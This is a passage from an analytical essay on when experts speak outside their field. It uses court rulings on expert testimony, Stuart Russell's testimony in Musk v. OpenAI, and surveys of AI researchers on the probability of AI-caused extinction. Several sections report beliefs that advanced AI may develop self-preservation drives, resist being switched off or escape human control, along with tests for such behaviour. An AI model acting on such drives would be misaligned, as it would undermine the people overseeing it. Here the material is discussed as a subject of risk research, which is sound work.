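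The verdict is surely correct, but the case weakens Ballantyne's view less than Watson supposes. The oncologist was asked what would best treat the cancer, while the haematologist had to decide what would be best for this patient, and she had more of the evidence for that. If fields are sets of questions, she was the better expert on the question she was answering. Ballantyne also says that fields blur together and share questions, so "isolated" is too strong a word for his view.

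Watson is more persuasive about what we should assume before we know the details. Ballantyne's principle puts the burden on experts who enter another field to defend themselves, while Watson would trust them as far as their competence extends into that field. A hospital lawyer may speak with authority about the legal definition of brain death, because hospital lawyers help write the policies that contain it, but not about ventilator settings. This seems a sensible way to judge researchers on the extinction. A geochemist's view on the age of a clay layer deserves more initial trust than her view on why crocodiles survived. Still, we have to know which question she is answering before we can say whether it falls where the two fields overlap.

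### Authority, and who draws the borders

DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, thinks Ballantyne misidentifies the fault. Ballantyne's principle applies to people who recognise that they lack something, but many trespassers never do. DiPaolo also wants an explanation in which the trespasser's expertise matters, because if the only fault is missing evidence, Pauling was no worse than a neighbour who recommends vitamin C.

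DiPaolo answers that trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices. People trusted Pauling about cancer because he was a great chemist, and most of them could not tell that his expertise in chemistry had little to do with cancer. This explains well why Pauling did more harm than the neighbour. It also suggests that the 1980 asteroid paper was not an abuse of authority, since it presented its measurements for other scientists to check.

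The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who has called philosophy useless, is a harder case. *Pseudoexpertise* notes that he does not claim to be an expert in philosophy when he talks about it. But his audience may trust him because he is a famous scientist, so DiPaolo could say that he should make his limits clear. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that even making those limits clear would not be enough in court.

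*Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts in other fields may have had a duty to speak up about the coronavirus, even though they should normally defer to specialists on scientific questions.

DiPaolo's account is about how experts should treat their audience, so the audience cannot use it to determine whether an expert is right. It also requires areas of expertise to have borders, because an expert can misuse authority in this way only by speaking outside their own area. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes speaking outside one's expertise as a potential abuse of authority. But the interviewees found it hard to say where one area of expertise ends and another begins. Some thought their training let them speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson but less than a specialist.

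The economist Noah Smith has asked who decides where the borders between fields lie. This matters because the people most eager to draw them often have something to gain. If palaeontologists could have claimed sole authority over the extinction in 1980, they could have dismissed the asteroid hypothesis without looking at the iridium. Leaving the decision to the public is difficult too. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople who try to work out for themselves which of two disagreeing experts to trust are doing something very like trespassing.

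A dispute over breast cancer screening in Canada shows why it matters how fields of expertise are defined. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* complains that kidney specialists chaired the national panel that wrote the screening guidelines in 2011 and 2018. The panel had no breast surgeon, radiologist or oncologist, and the article suggests that its members were working outside their expertise.

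That complaint is fair about what a mammogram can detect. But a screening guideline also depends on reading large trials and weighing lives saved against false alarms and unnecessary surgery. A kidney specialist trained in assessing trials may be better at part of this than a radiologist, who may also have a professional stake in screening. Each side can define the question so that its own members are the experts and the others are trespassers.

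It may be more useful to compare how often later trials have supported the guidelines of panels with and without specialists in the disease. If the panels with specialists have done better, that is a reason to include specialists next time, wherever the border of radiology lies.

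## The lie detector and Musk v. OpenAI: how courts assign a question to a field

Judges have to draw clear borders between fields because they decide which experts a jury may hear. The best-known early US rule for making that decision comes from a murder trial in which the defence wanted to use a lie detector.

James Frye confessed to killing a doctor in Washington and then withdrew his confession. In 1922 the psychologist William Marston visited him in jail, measured his blood pressure while questioning him, and concluded that he was truthful when he denied the killing. Marston's theory was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes a conscious effort that raises blood pressure. The trial judge would not let Marston testify, and the jury convicted Frye.

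The appeal court upheld the conviction in *Frye v. United States* (1923). The judges accepted that it is hard to say when a discovery stops being experimental, but ruled that the principle behind an expert's testimony must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". They found that Marston's test had not yet gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists.

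### Choosing the field

The judges did not explain why the test belonged to physiology and psychology. The choice was natural, since the theory is about how the mind affects the body. But if they had treated lie detection as a field of its own, the test might well have passed, because only a handful of people used blood pressure to detect lies in 1923, and presumably most of them believed in it.

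The choice mattered more once lie detection became a profession. Polygraph examiners have their own training schools, journal and national association. They accept the method, which is unsurprising because they earn their living from it. Scientists are more doubtful. In 1997 the psychologists William Iacono and David Lykken published a survey of members of a society for psychophysiology, the study of how mental states show up in the body. Only about a third thought that the most common type of polygraph test rested on sound psychological principles. In earlier surveys of the same society, about 60 percent had said that polygraph results were useful alongside other information. General acceptance therefore depends on whom a court counts and on which claim they are asked to accept.

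Two state courts disagreed over whether to admit voiceprints, charts of speech sounds that examiners compare to identify a speaker. The highest court in Massachusetts admitted them in 1975, giving most weight to experts who had worked with the technique. A year later, in *People v. Kelly*, the California Supreme Court excluded them. The prosecution's only witness on whether scientists accepted voiceprints was a police officer who had built his career on them, and the judges doubted that he could report scientific opinion fairly.

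A court can make almost any method pass by defining the field narrowly, because people who use a method usually accept it, or make almost any new method fail by defining the field so broadly that most scientists in it have never heard of the method. In 1958 a California court considered a test for recent drug use, in which a doctor injected the suspect with a drug called Nalline and watched the pupils. Most doctors knew nothing about the test, but the court admitted the results because the specialists who could be expected to know it accepted it. That seems sensible, but the same reasoning would let polygraph examiners decide whether the polygraph is accepted.

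The Frye test also mixes two accounts of a domain. A method belongs to physiology because of its subject matter, but its acceptance depends on the community of physiologists. If a court defined domains only by their communities, as Collins does when he counts astrologers as experts in astrology, it would have no grounds to exclude an astrologer's testimony.

### From acceptance to reliability

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Two boys had been born with malformed limbs after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 studies covering over 130,000 patients and found none that showed the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies,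 the drug's chemical structure and their own reanalysis of the human studies. The lower courts had excluded this evidence under Frye.

The Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's testimony is relevant and reliable, and suggested several things to consider:

- whether people can test the theory or technique, and have done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it, usually through publication;
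- how often it gives wrong results, and whether any standards control its use;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

Acceptance became one consideration among several. The families still lost, because the appeals court reconsidered the case and excluded their experts under the new test.

A test's error rate is hard to supply because it depends on which cases we count. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident, such as a theft, can separate liars from truth-tellers much better than chance, though far from perfectly. To show how screening employees for spies differs, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test set to catch eight of the ten. The test would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy.

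*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists. A tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan had blown out, killing a passenger. His expert, Dennis Carlson, was a mechanical engineer who had worked for Michelin for ten years. Carlson looked for four signs that a driver had run the tyre overloaded or underinflated. If he found fewer than two, he blamed a defect in the tyre. Carmichael's tyre was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. It showed all four signs to some extent, but Carlson judged them too slight to matter. He also could not say whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

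The Supreme Court agreed that the trial judge could exclude Carlson's testimony. It did not deny that an engineer can learn a great deal by looking at and feeling a tyre, but it asked whether Carlson could use this method to find out why this particular tyre had failed. The justices were therefore testing his reliability on something close to a single question, and his profession and years at Michelin were not enough to establish that reliability.

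The justices also said that general acceptance does not help to show that testimony is reliable when the discipline itself is unreliable, and they gave astrology and necromancy as examples. This removes the easiest way of passing the Frye test. But a judge still has to identify a field, because the justices wanted an expert in court to be as careful as an expert "in the relevant field" would be at work.

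In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled that fingerprint examiners could not tell a jury that two prints matched. The examiners accepted their own method, but he gave this little weight because he did not consider them a scientific community. In March he reversed the ruling. He had heard more evidence about how examiners work, and he now thought that *Kumho Tire* allowed courts to count a technical community's acceptance too.

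Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains most of these requirements. The witness must be qualified and able to help the jury, and the testimony must rest on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 added that the side calling the expert must show the judge that these requirements are more likely than not met. Some judges had been leaving weak data or a doubtful application of a method for the jury to weigh, and the committee that wrote the amendment wanted judges to decide those questions first. The amendment also changed the last requirement so that the expert's opinion itself must reflect a reliable use of the method, which makes it harder for an examiner with a sound method to claim more certainty than the method supports.

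Rule 702 applies only in federal courts. Several states still use the *Frye* test or a version of it, and California uses the *Kelly* version for new scientific techniques.

### Witnesses who leave their field

In 1999 the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified at the English trial of Sally Clark for the murder of her two baby sons. A study had put the chance of a cot death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. Meadow squared this and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths was about 1 in 73 million. Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent, because mothers very rarely murder two babies either. The jury convicted her, and she spent more than three years in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction.

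Meadow knew a great deal about sick children, but he was giving evidence about probability. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses have a duty not to trespass in this way on fields outside their expertise, and that judges should not allow them to testify if the trespassing is recognisable. Judges, lawyers and jurors can often recognise it by examining the witness's credentials and track record. If a trespasser does testify, the opposing lawyers should expose the trespassing in cross-examination and jurors should give the testimony less weight. On this view, Meadow would still have been trespassing if he had told the jury that he was not speaking as a statistician.

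Checking credentials works well for Meadow, whose qualifications were in medicine. It would have worked less well for Dieter Köhler, the chest specialist who was wrong about diesel fumes, because a judge would see a professor of lung medicine talking about lungs. Carlson's credentials matched his subject, since he was a tyre engineer discussing a tyre. A polygraph examiner also has excellent credentials in polygraphy. Credentials therefore help only if the judge already knows which questions the witness's training prepares people to answer.

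### Stuart Russell's four opinions

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2024 he sued it, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable mission in order to make money. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and has long warned that AI could escape human control.

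OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Stuart Russell. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* quotes the motion, in which OpenAI's lawyers called his views "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist". It also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a statement with Russell in 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman's signature is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it does little to show that Russell's opinion is reliable, because two people can share a worry without either having reached it by a sound method.

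At a hearing on 13 March 2026, OpenAI's lawyers did not dispute Russell's academic credentials but argued, according to Local News Matters, that his opinions lacked adequate scientific authority and were simply his personal views. Judge Gonzalez Rogers made no final ruling but said she would probably allow the opinions. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least exclude any testimony that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He said Russell had no scientific basis for putting this risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, and that the testimony might make jurors afraid for themselves and their families. The judge agreed to reconsider this part.

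The yearly figure sounds smaller than it is. If *p* is the chance of extinction in each year, given that it has not happened already, the chance over ten years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

This comes to 9.6 percent when *p* is 1 percent, and to 26.3 percent when *p* is 3 percent.

This was probably not Russell's own estimate. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony of 2 December 2025, in which a lawyer asked him whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk. Russell answered that it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He mentioned that the economist Daron Acemoglu had spoken of a 25 percent risk, but said he didn't know where the number came from, only that it was Acemoglu's best guess. A constant risk of about 2.8 percent a year gives a 25 percent risk over ten years,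 so the lawyer's range may have been other people's guesses converted to yearly figures.

Russell's own argument did not need a probability of this kind. He said that people would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year, and that nothing the companies' leaders had said gave reason to believe the real risk was near that low. Even 1 percent a year would be a million times higher. Few people are better placed than Russell to judge whether anyone has shown that AI systems are that safe, since that is a question about AI. But the argument also depends on what risk humanity would accept, which is a question about ethics and public opinion, on which a computer scientist has no special authority.

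Gonzalez Rogers issued her written ruling on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found Russell qualified to give opinions on AI's power to transform society, its risks and the incentives driving it, and then ruled on each of his four opinions. The third concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at almost everything they do.

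| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Allowed | It bore directly on Musk's theory of the case |
| Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks | Allowed | The same |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Allowed | His long experience in AI, and his evidence of massive private investment |
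| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | He cited other people's probabilities without adopting them, and they could unfairly prejudice the jury |

The third opinion is the most interesting for the choice of field. How companies and governments respond to incentives is a matter for economists and political scientists, and OpenAI objected that Russell relied on little more than his own "say-so" and an anonymous news article. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell had studied AI for nearly fifty years, had worked on AI safety policy and had helped to found an international association for safe and ethical AI. In effect, she treated AI and its risks as one broad field that includes how the people who build AI behave. A stricter judge could have said this opinion was outside his expertise. But someone who has watched an industry for decades may well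 know what drives it, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge him in cross-examination.

She excluded the fourth opinion on grounds of hearsay and unfair prejudice, not because it lay outside Russell's expertise. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone uses to prove that what it asserts is true. An expert may consider other people's findings in forming an opinion but may not simply pass them on to the jury. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own, so nobody in court could be questioned about how they had been reached. On unfair prejudice, she relied on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of such prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof.

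Another ruling in the same order suggests that the lack of an accepted method was not by itself enough to exclude an expert's testimony. Musk's expert on damages, Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that he had used no accepted methodology, but the judge allowed the estimate because he had explained the four factors behind it, including Musk's share of the early funding and the stake the founders had proposed to give Musk. She noted that start-ups are hard to value and that the facts of the case were new. Wazzan's ten years of experience funding start-ups had also helped at the March hearing.

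If Russell had given his own probability and explained its basis, the hearsay objection would have lost most of its force. His estimate would still have been weaker than Wazzan's in one respect, because investors eventually learn what a start-up is worth, but no one has been able to check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against the outcome.

### "This is not that trial"

The dispute resumed on 30 April, when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, wanted to show the jury a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo thought the judge had barred only numerical estimates. There was some reason to think so, since she had based the prejudice ruling on unsupported probabilities, but she had also excluded the whole of the fourth opinion, which contained no number. The judge now said that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

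Molo protested that these risks were "scientifically accepted" and that many experts worldwide believed in them, which is close to an argument from general acceptance. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers as replying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might one day hold such a trial. The claims before her were about a charitable trust, and she did not respond to Molo by asking which scientists accepted the risks.

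NTD also quotes her as saying that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible". This is weak evidence that she found the risk of extinction not credible, because it was a brief reply in an argument before the jury came in, and the reason she went on to give was the scope of the trial. Neither that ruling nor the March order decides whether anyone can be an expert on AI catastrophe, since a judge who thought Russell the world's leading authority on extinction could have made both.

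Russell testified on 4 May about the dangers of cyberattacks, AI systems whose aims differ from their makers', and a race in which the first company to reach AGI takes everything. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reports his main conclusion, that there is a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety".

Even these narrower subjects led to arguments about what Russell could say. TechYes' *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026) describes how he moved from discrimination by algorithms to the loss of jobs, which he expected to accelerate. OpenAI's lawyer objected that this was speculative, and the judge asked Musk's side to move on. When Russell brought up Anthropic's AI model Mythos, the judge struck the remark from the record as outside the scope of his testimony. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that he had not assessed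 OpenAI's structure or its particular safety policies, according to Powered by AI's *Elon Musk's only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026). Russell was an expert on the dangers of AI in general, but the jury had to decide what one company had promised and done. Musk lost the case and said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### If a court had to decide

In November 2026, four advocacy groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco that could raise the issue more directly. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX and, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), want to halt further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies' own warnings of catastrophe are right and have the support of "science and independent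 experts in the field". If the court hears evidence, the judge will want to know which field the groups mean.

The suit is in a state court, so California's rules apply. If an expert's way of estimating the risk counts as a new scientific technique, the groups would have to show under *Kelly* that the relevant scientists generally accept it. A witness who gives a considered judgment might avoid that test. But since *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges must also exclude speculative expert opinions. In that case, a small maker of dental implants had earned about $100,000 in its best year. Its expert compared it with industry leaders and put its lost profits at between $220 million and more than $1 billion. The state's Supreme Court agreed that the trial judge could exclude his testimony. The width of that range suggested that his method did not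 constrain the answer. A judge might think the same of experts whose estimates of the probability of extinction run from below 1 percent to above 50 percent.

Unfair prejudice would matter less than it did in Oakland, because California judges decide claims of this kind without a jury.

A judge in either state or federal court would first need an exact claim. "AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless these companies stop" is a much stronger claim than "AI could cause a catastrophe," since many unlikely things could happen. The stronger claim also depends partly on whether other companies or countries would carry on without them. The difference matters under *Kumho Tire* because an expert may be reliable on the weaker claim and not on the stronger one.

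The judge would next have to choose a field. If she chose machine learning, general acceptance would depend on what AI researchers as a whole believe. If she chose AI safety, it would depend on what AI safety researchers believe, and the companies would compare them to polygraph examiners because many took up the subject when they were already worried. If she chose forecasting, she would need to know whether skill at predicting elections and wars extends to an unprecedented event.

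The considerations from *Daubert* would be hardest to satisfy for the whole question, because nobody can test a prediction of human extinction in advance or give its rate of error. Researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a model breaks into other computers or resists being switched off, then publish the results and let others repeat the tests. A judge could hear a computer scientist on those experiments and specialists from other fields on the remaining parts. Courts routinely divide testimony this way. In a case about a dangerous drug, one expert may testify that the drug can cause an illness, another that it made this patient ill, and a third about lost earnings.

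The judge or jury then has to put the parts together. The court doesn't need to find an expert on the whole question, but the hardest step is left to people who aren't experts on any part of it. They could easily make the mistake of the investor who multiplied two sound probabilities that did not belong together, or Meadow's mistake of treating connected events as independent.

The groups might also get some probabilities into evidence without calling an expert. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Courts generally let one side use the other side's statements against it, even if the speaker was not an expert. So a figure that Russell could not repeat in Oakland might be admissible in San Francisco if it came from the head of a company being sued. Its value as evidence would still depend on how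 Amodei arrived at it and what he counted as going badly, which may include much more than an AI catastrophe.

A court may decide a case without having to judge the science, as two courts did in a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the project because they feared the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. The judge dismissed the case because American involvement in the project was too small for the environmental law they relied on to apply. In 2010 the appeal court ruled that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue.

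The legal scholar Eric Johnson argued at the time that a court that had to judge the risk would be in an awkward position, because only particle physicists understood it well and most of them wanted the collider to run. He suggested that judges could instead look for signs that the safety research might be wrong, such as a history of revised arguments, untested theory or a strong interest in the result. A judge in San Francisco could do the same with the AI companies' engineers, who know the systems better than anyone and often own shares in those companies.

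## Surveys of AI researchers: the question given to those who build AI

A judge who wanted to know what AI researchers as a whole believe about catastrophe could turn to surveys. The organisers of these surveys follow the subject-matter account, asking people who publish on AI because the question is about AI. Journalists often do the same on a smaller scale. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) collects five experts' answers to that question for the website The Conversation, and three of them said no. But someone who thinks the probability is 5 percent could reasonably say either yes or no, so the organisers of larger surveys ask for probabilities.

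### The 2023 survey

The most widely used figures come from a survey that the research organisation AI Impacts ran in October 2023. It invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 people replied, or 15 percent of those with working email addresses. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

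Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024. In October 2025, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described the new results as "coming soon". A year later, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models and still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But someone could favour that policy while thinking extinction very unlikely.

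In 2023 Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is slightly narrower than AI catastrophe, because it excludes disasters that kill a large share of humanity if the survivors recover. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| What would cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10 percent |
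|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5 percent | 47 percent |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10 percent | 51 percent |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 41 percent |

Opinions varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2 percent to the version in the top row, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high probabilities. On a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

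The medians in the table make the answers look more inconsistent than they are. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median is higher. But people tend to answer in round numbers, so a few respondents moving from 5 to 10 percent can double the median. The shares of respondents who answered at least 10 percent differ by only four points, which could be chance.

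Wording had a much larger effect on predictions of when AI would outperform people. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought this had a 50 percent chance of being possible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which put the 50 percent point 34 years away. Combining both groups gives 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The gap is hard to explain, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

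The extinction figures are steadier than the dates, but that may be because 5 percent is an easy answer to give for something unlikely but worrying. Grace discusses the objection that people who say 5 percent may mean something far smaller. Someone who has never had to distinguish 5 percent from 0.05 percent might well choose 5 percent because it is more familiar.

### Bias and expertise

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and its links to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The survey's funders also support work on AI safety. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the median answer would be too high.

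Grace has a good answer to the objection that people who fear AI were more likely to take the survey. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. These respondents had at most discussed the subject a few times, and some could not remember thinking about it at all, so they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they feared AI.

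The same answer makes it harder to treat the 5 percent as expert opinion. People who have barely considered a question may know a great deal about training AI models, but they have not applied that knowledge to it. The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few activists, but much weaker evidence that the probability is near 5 percent. Grace and colleagues say that AI researchers may lack "expertise in non-technical factors".

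The most experienced researchers differed only slightly from the rest, though we might also expect a larger difference if knowledge of AI largely determined the answer. Among all respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 56 percent of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 percent of those with at least twenty years in their field. Answers to the extinction questions varied more with where people had studied, even though the mathematics of machine learning is the same everywhere. The median was 10 percent for those who took their first degree in Asia and 5 percent for those who took it in Europe or North America.

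### Tool or agent

Grace's survey shows how much AI researchers disagree but gives little evidence about why. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a much smaller survey to look for the reasons. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10 percent). Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the conferences that Grace used. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students, some 20 professional acquaintances, and researchers from the AI safety fellowship that supported the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety.

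Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field found that their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they wanted more caution. Many respondents must have held opinions from both clusters, because Field counted two opinions as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one opinion accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other.

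| Statement (average rating) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

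The three groups roughly agreed that drives towards self-preservation would emerge. They disagreed much more about whether people could still switch the system off, so that may be the more important crux. However, the averages for safety researchers are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them responded.

Field's headline result is that 78 percent of respondents (77 percent in the detailed results) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Taken alone, this figure could suggest more alarm than respondents felt, because 43 percent also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to at least 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, just as an engineer can think that the public exaggerates the danger of bridges collapsing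 and still want bridge designers to worry about it.

### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

Field also asked how well respondents knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21 percent knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). The difference was larger for scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this concept, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But only about 25 people knew it, so the 15 percent is about four people.

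Field thinks that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. If so, many people who build AI lack part of the relevant expertise, much as a good programmer may know little about computer security. Someone who believes that an off switch solves the problem, and has never met the argument that a capable system would have reasons to stop people from using it, lacks knowledge they need to judge the question.

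But the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Field lists self-selection among the survey's limitations. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a median of about 50 percent to a question almost identical to the one that produced 5 percent among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection in the audience, although the wording also differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart.

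Field's survey included an experiment that bears on the choice between these readings. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, the warnings should have raised concern. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading gives someone little familiarity with a literature, though, so the result is only weak evidence against Field's explanation.

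Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Although 63 percent of respondents barely knew the name "instrumental convergence", 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation, which is nearly the same idea. About four in ten respondents were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine learning theory, yet few people would conclude that these respondents know nothing about machine learning.

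The 2023 survey's results were similarly mixed. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI gave a median probability of 9 percent for extinction, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little. But both groups gave a median of 5 percent on the separate question about extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues note that thinking more about a subject should improve people's predictions, but that people may also think more about it because they are concerned.

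Both explanations are probably partly right, and a one-time survey cannot separate them. A better test would be to randomly assign AI researchers to a full course on the safety literature and see whether their answers changed. Even that would show only whether the literature is persuasive, so researchers also have to test whether real AI systems behave as its concepts predict.

### How a column in a spreadsheet became a finding

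An earlier comparison of experts with other people, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), shows how much can depend on who counts as an expert. They collected 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, some dating from the 1950s, and expected them to be poor. Most of the people making the predictions would never find out whether they had been right. Of the features that Shanteau lists as helping or hindering experts, only one clearly favoured people predicting AI, which was that everyone expects some errors.

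Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions from experts with 33 from non-experts and reported that the two sets looked almost identical. About a third of the predictions in each set put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an expert on when AI would arrive.

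Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. One column recorded how each person reached a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that an expert had relied on intuition or that someone else had relied on experts. Sixty-two predictions had this label, and Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong had probably taken it to identify experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted a researcher could count as an expert. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec and three other people each appeared in both groups.

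Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what people did. The AGI researchers in the table are those who were trying to build AGI itself.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 percent | 8 percent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 percent | 23 percent |
| Futurists | 47 percent | 20 percent |
| Others | 13 percent | 50 percent |

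Whether experts predict like other people depends on whether the domain is AGI or AI research in general, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers' predictions look much like those of futurists, while AI researchers in general expect AI later than futurists do but sooner than everyone else. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it, so the top row may have the same self-selection problem as Field's survey.

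None of these comparisons measures reliability, because whether two groups give the same dates does not show whether either is right. The mistake also did not affect Armstrong and Sotala's argument from Shanteau's list, which did not depend on the spreadsheet. They made a good case that it was hard to become skilled at predicting when AI would arrive, but they did not show that AI researchers had no advantage.

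### Predictions of AI in 2026

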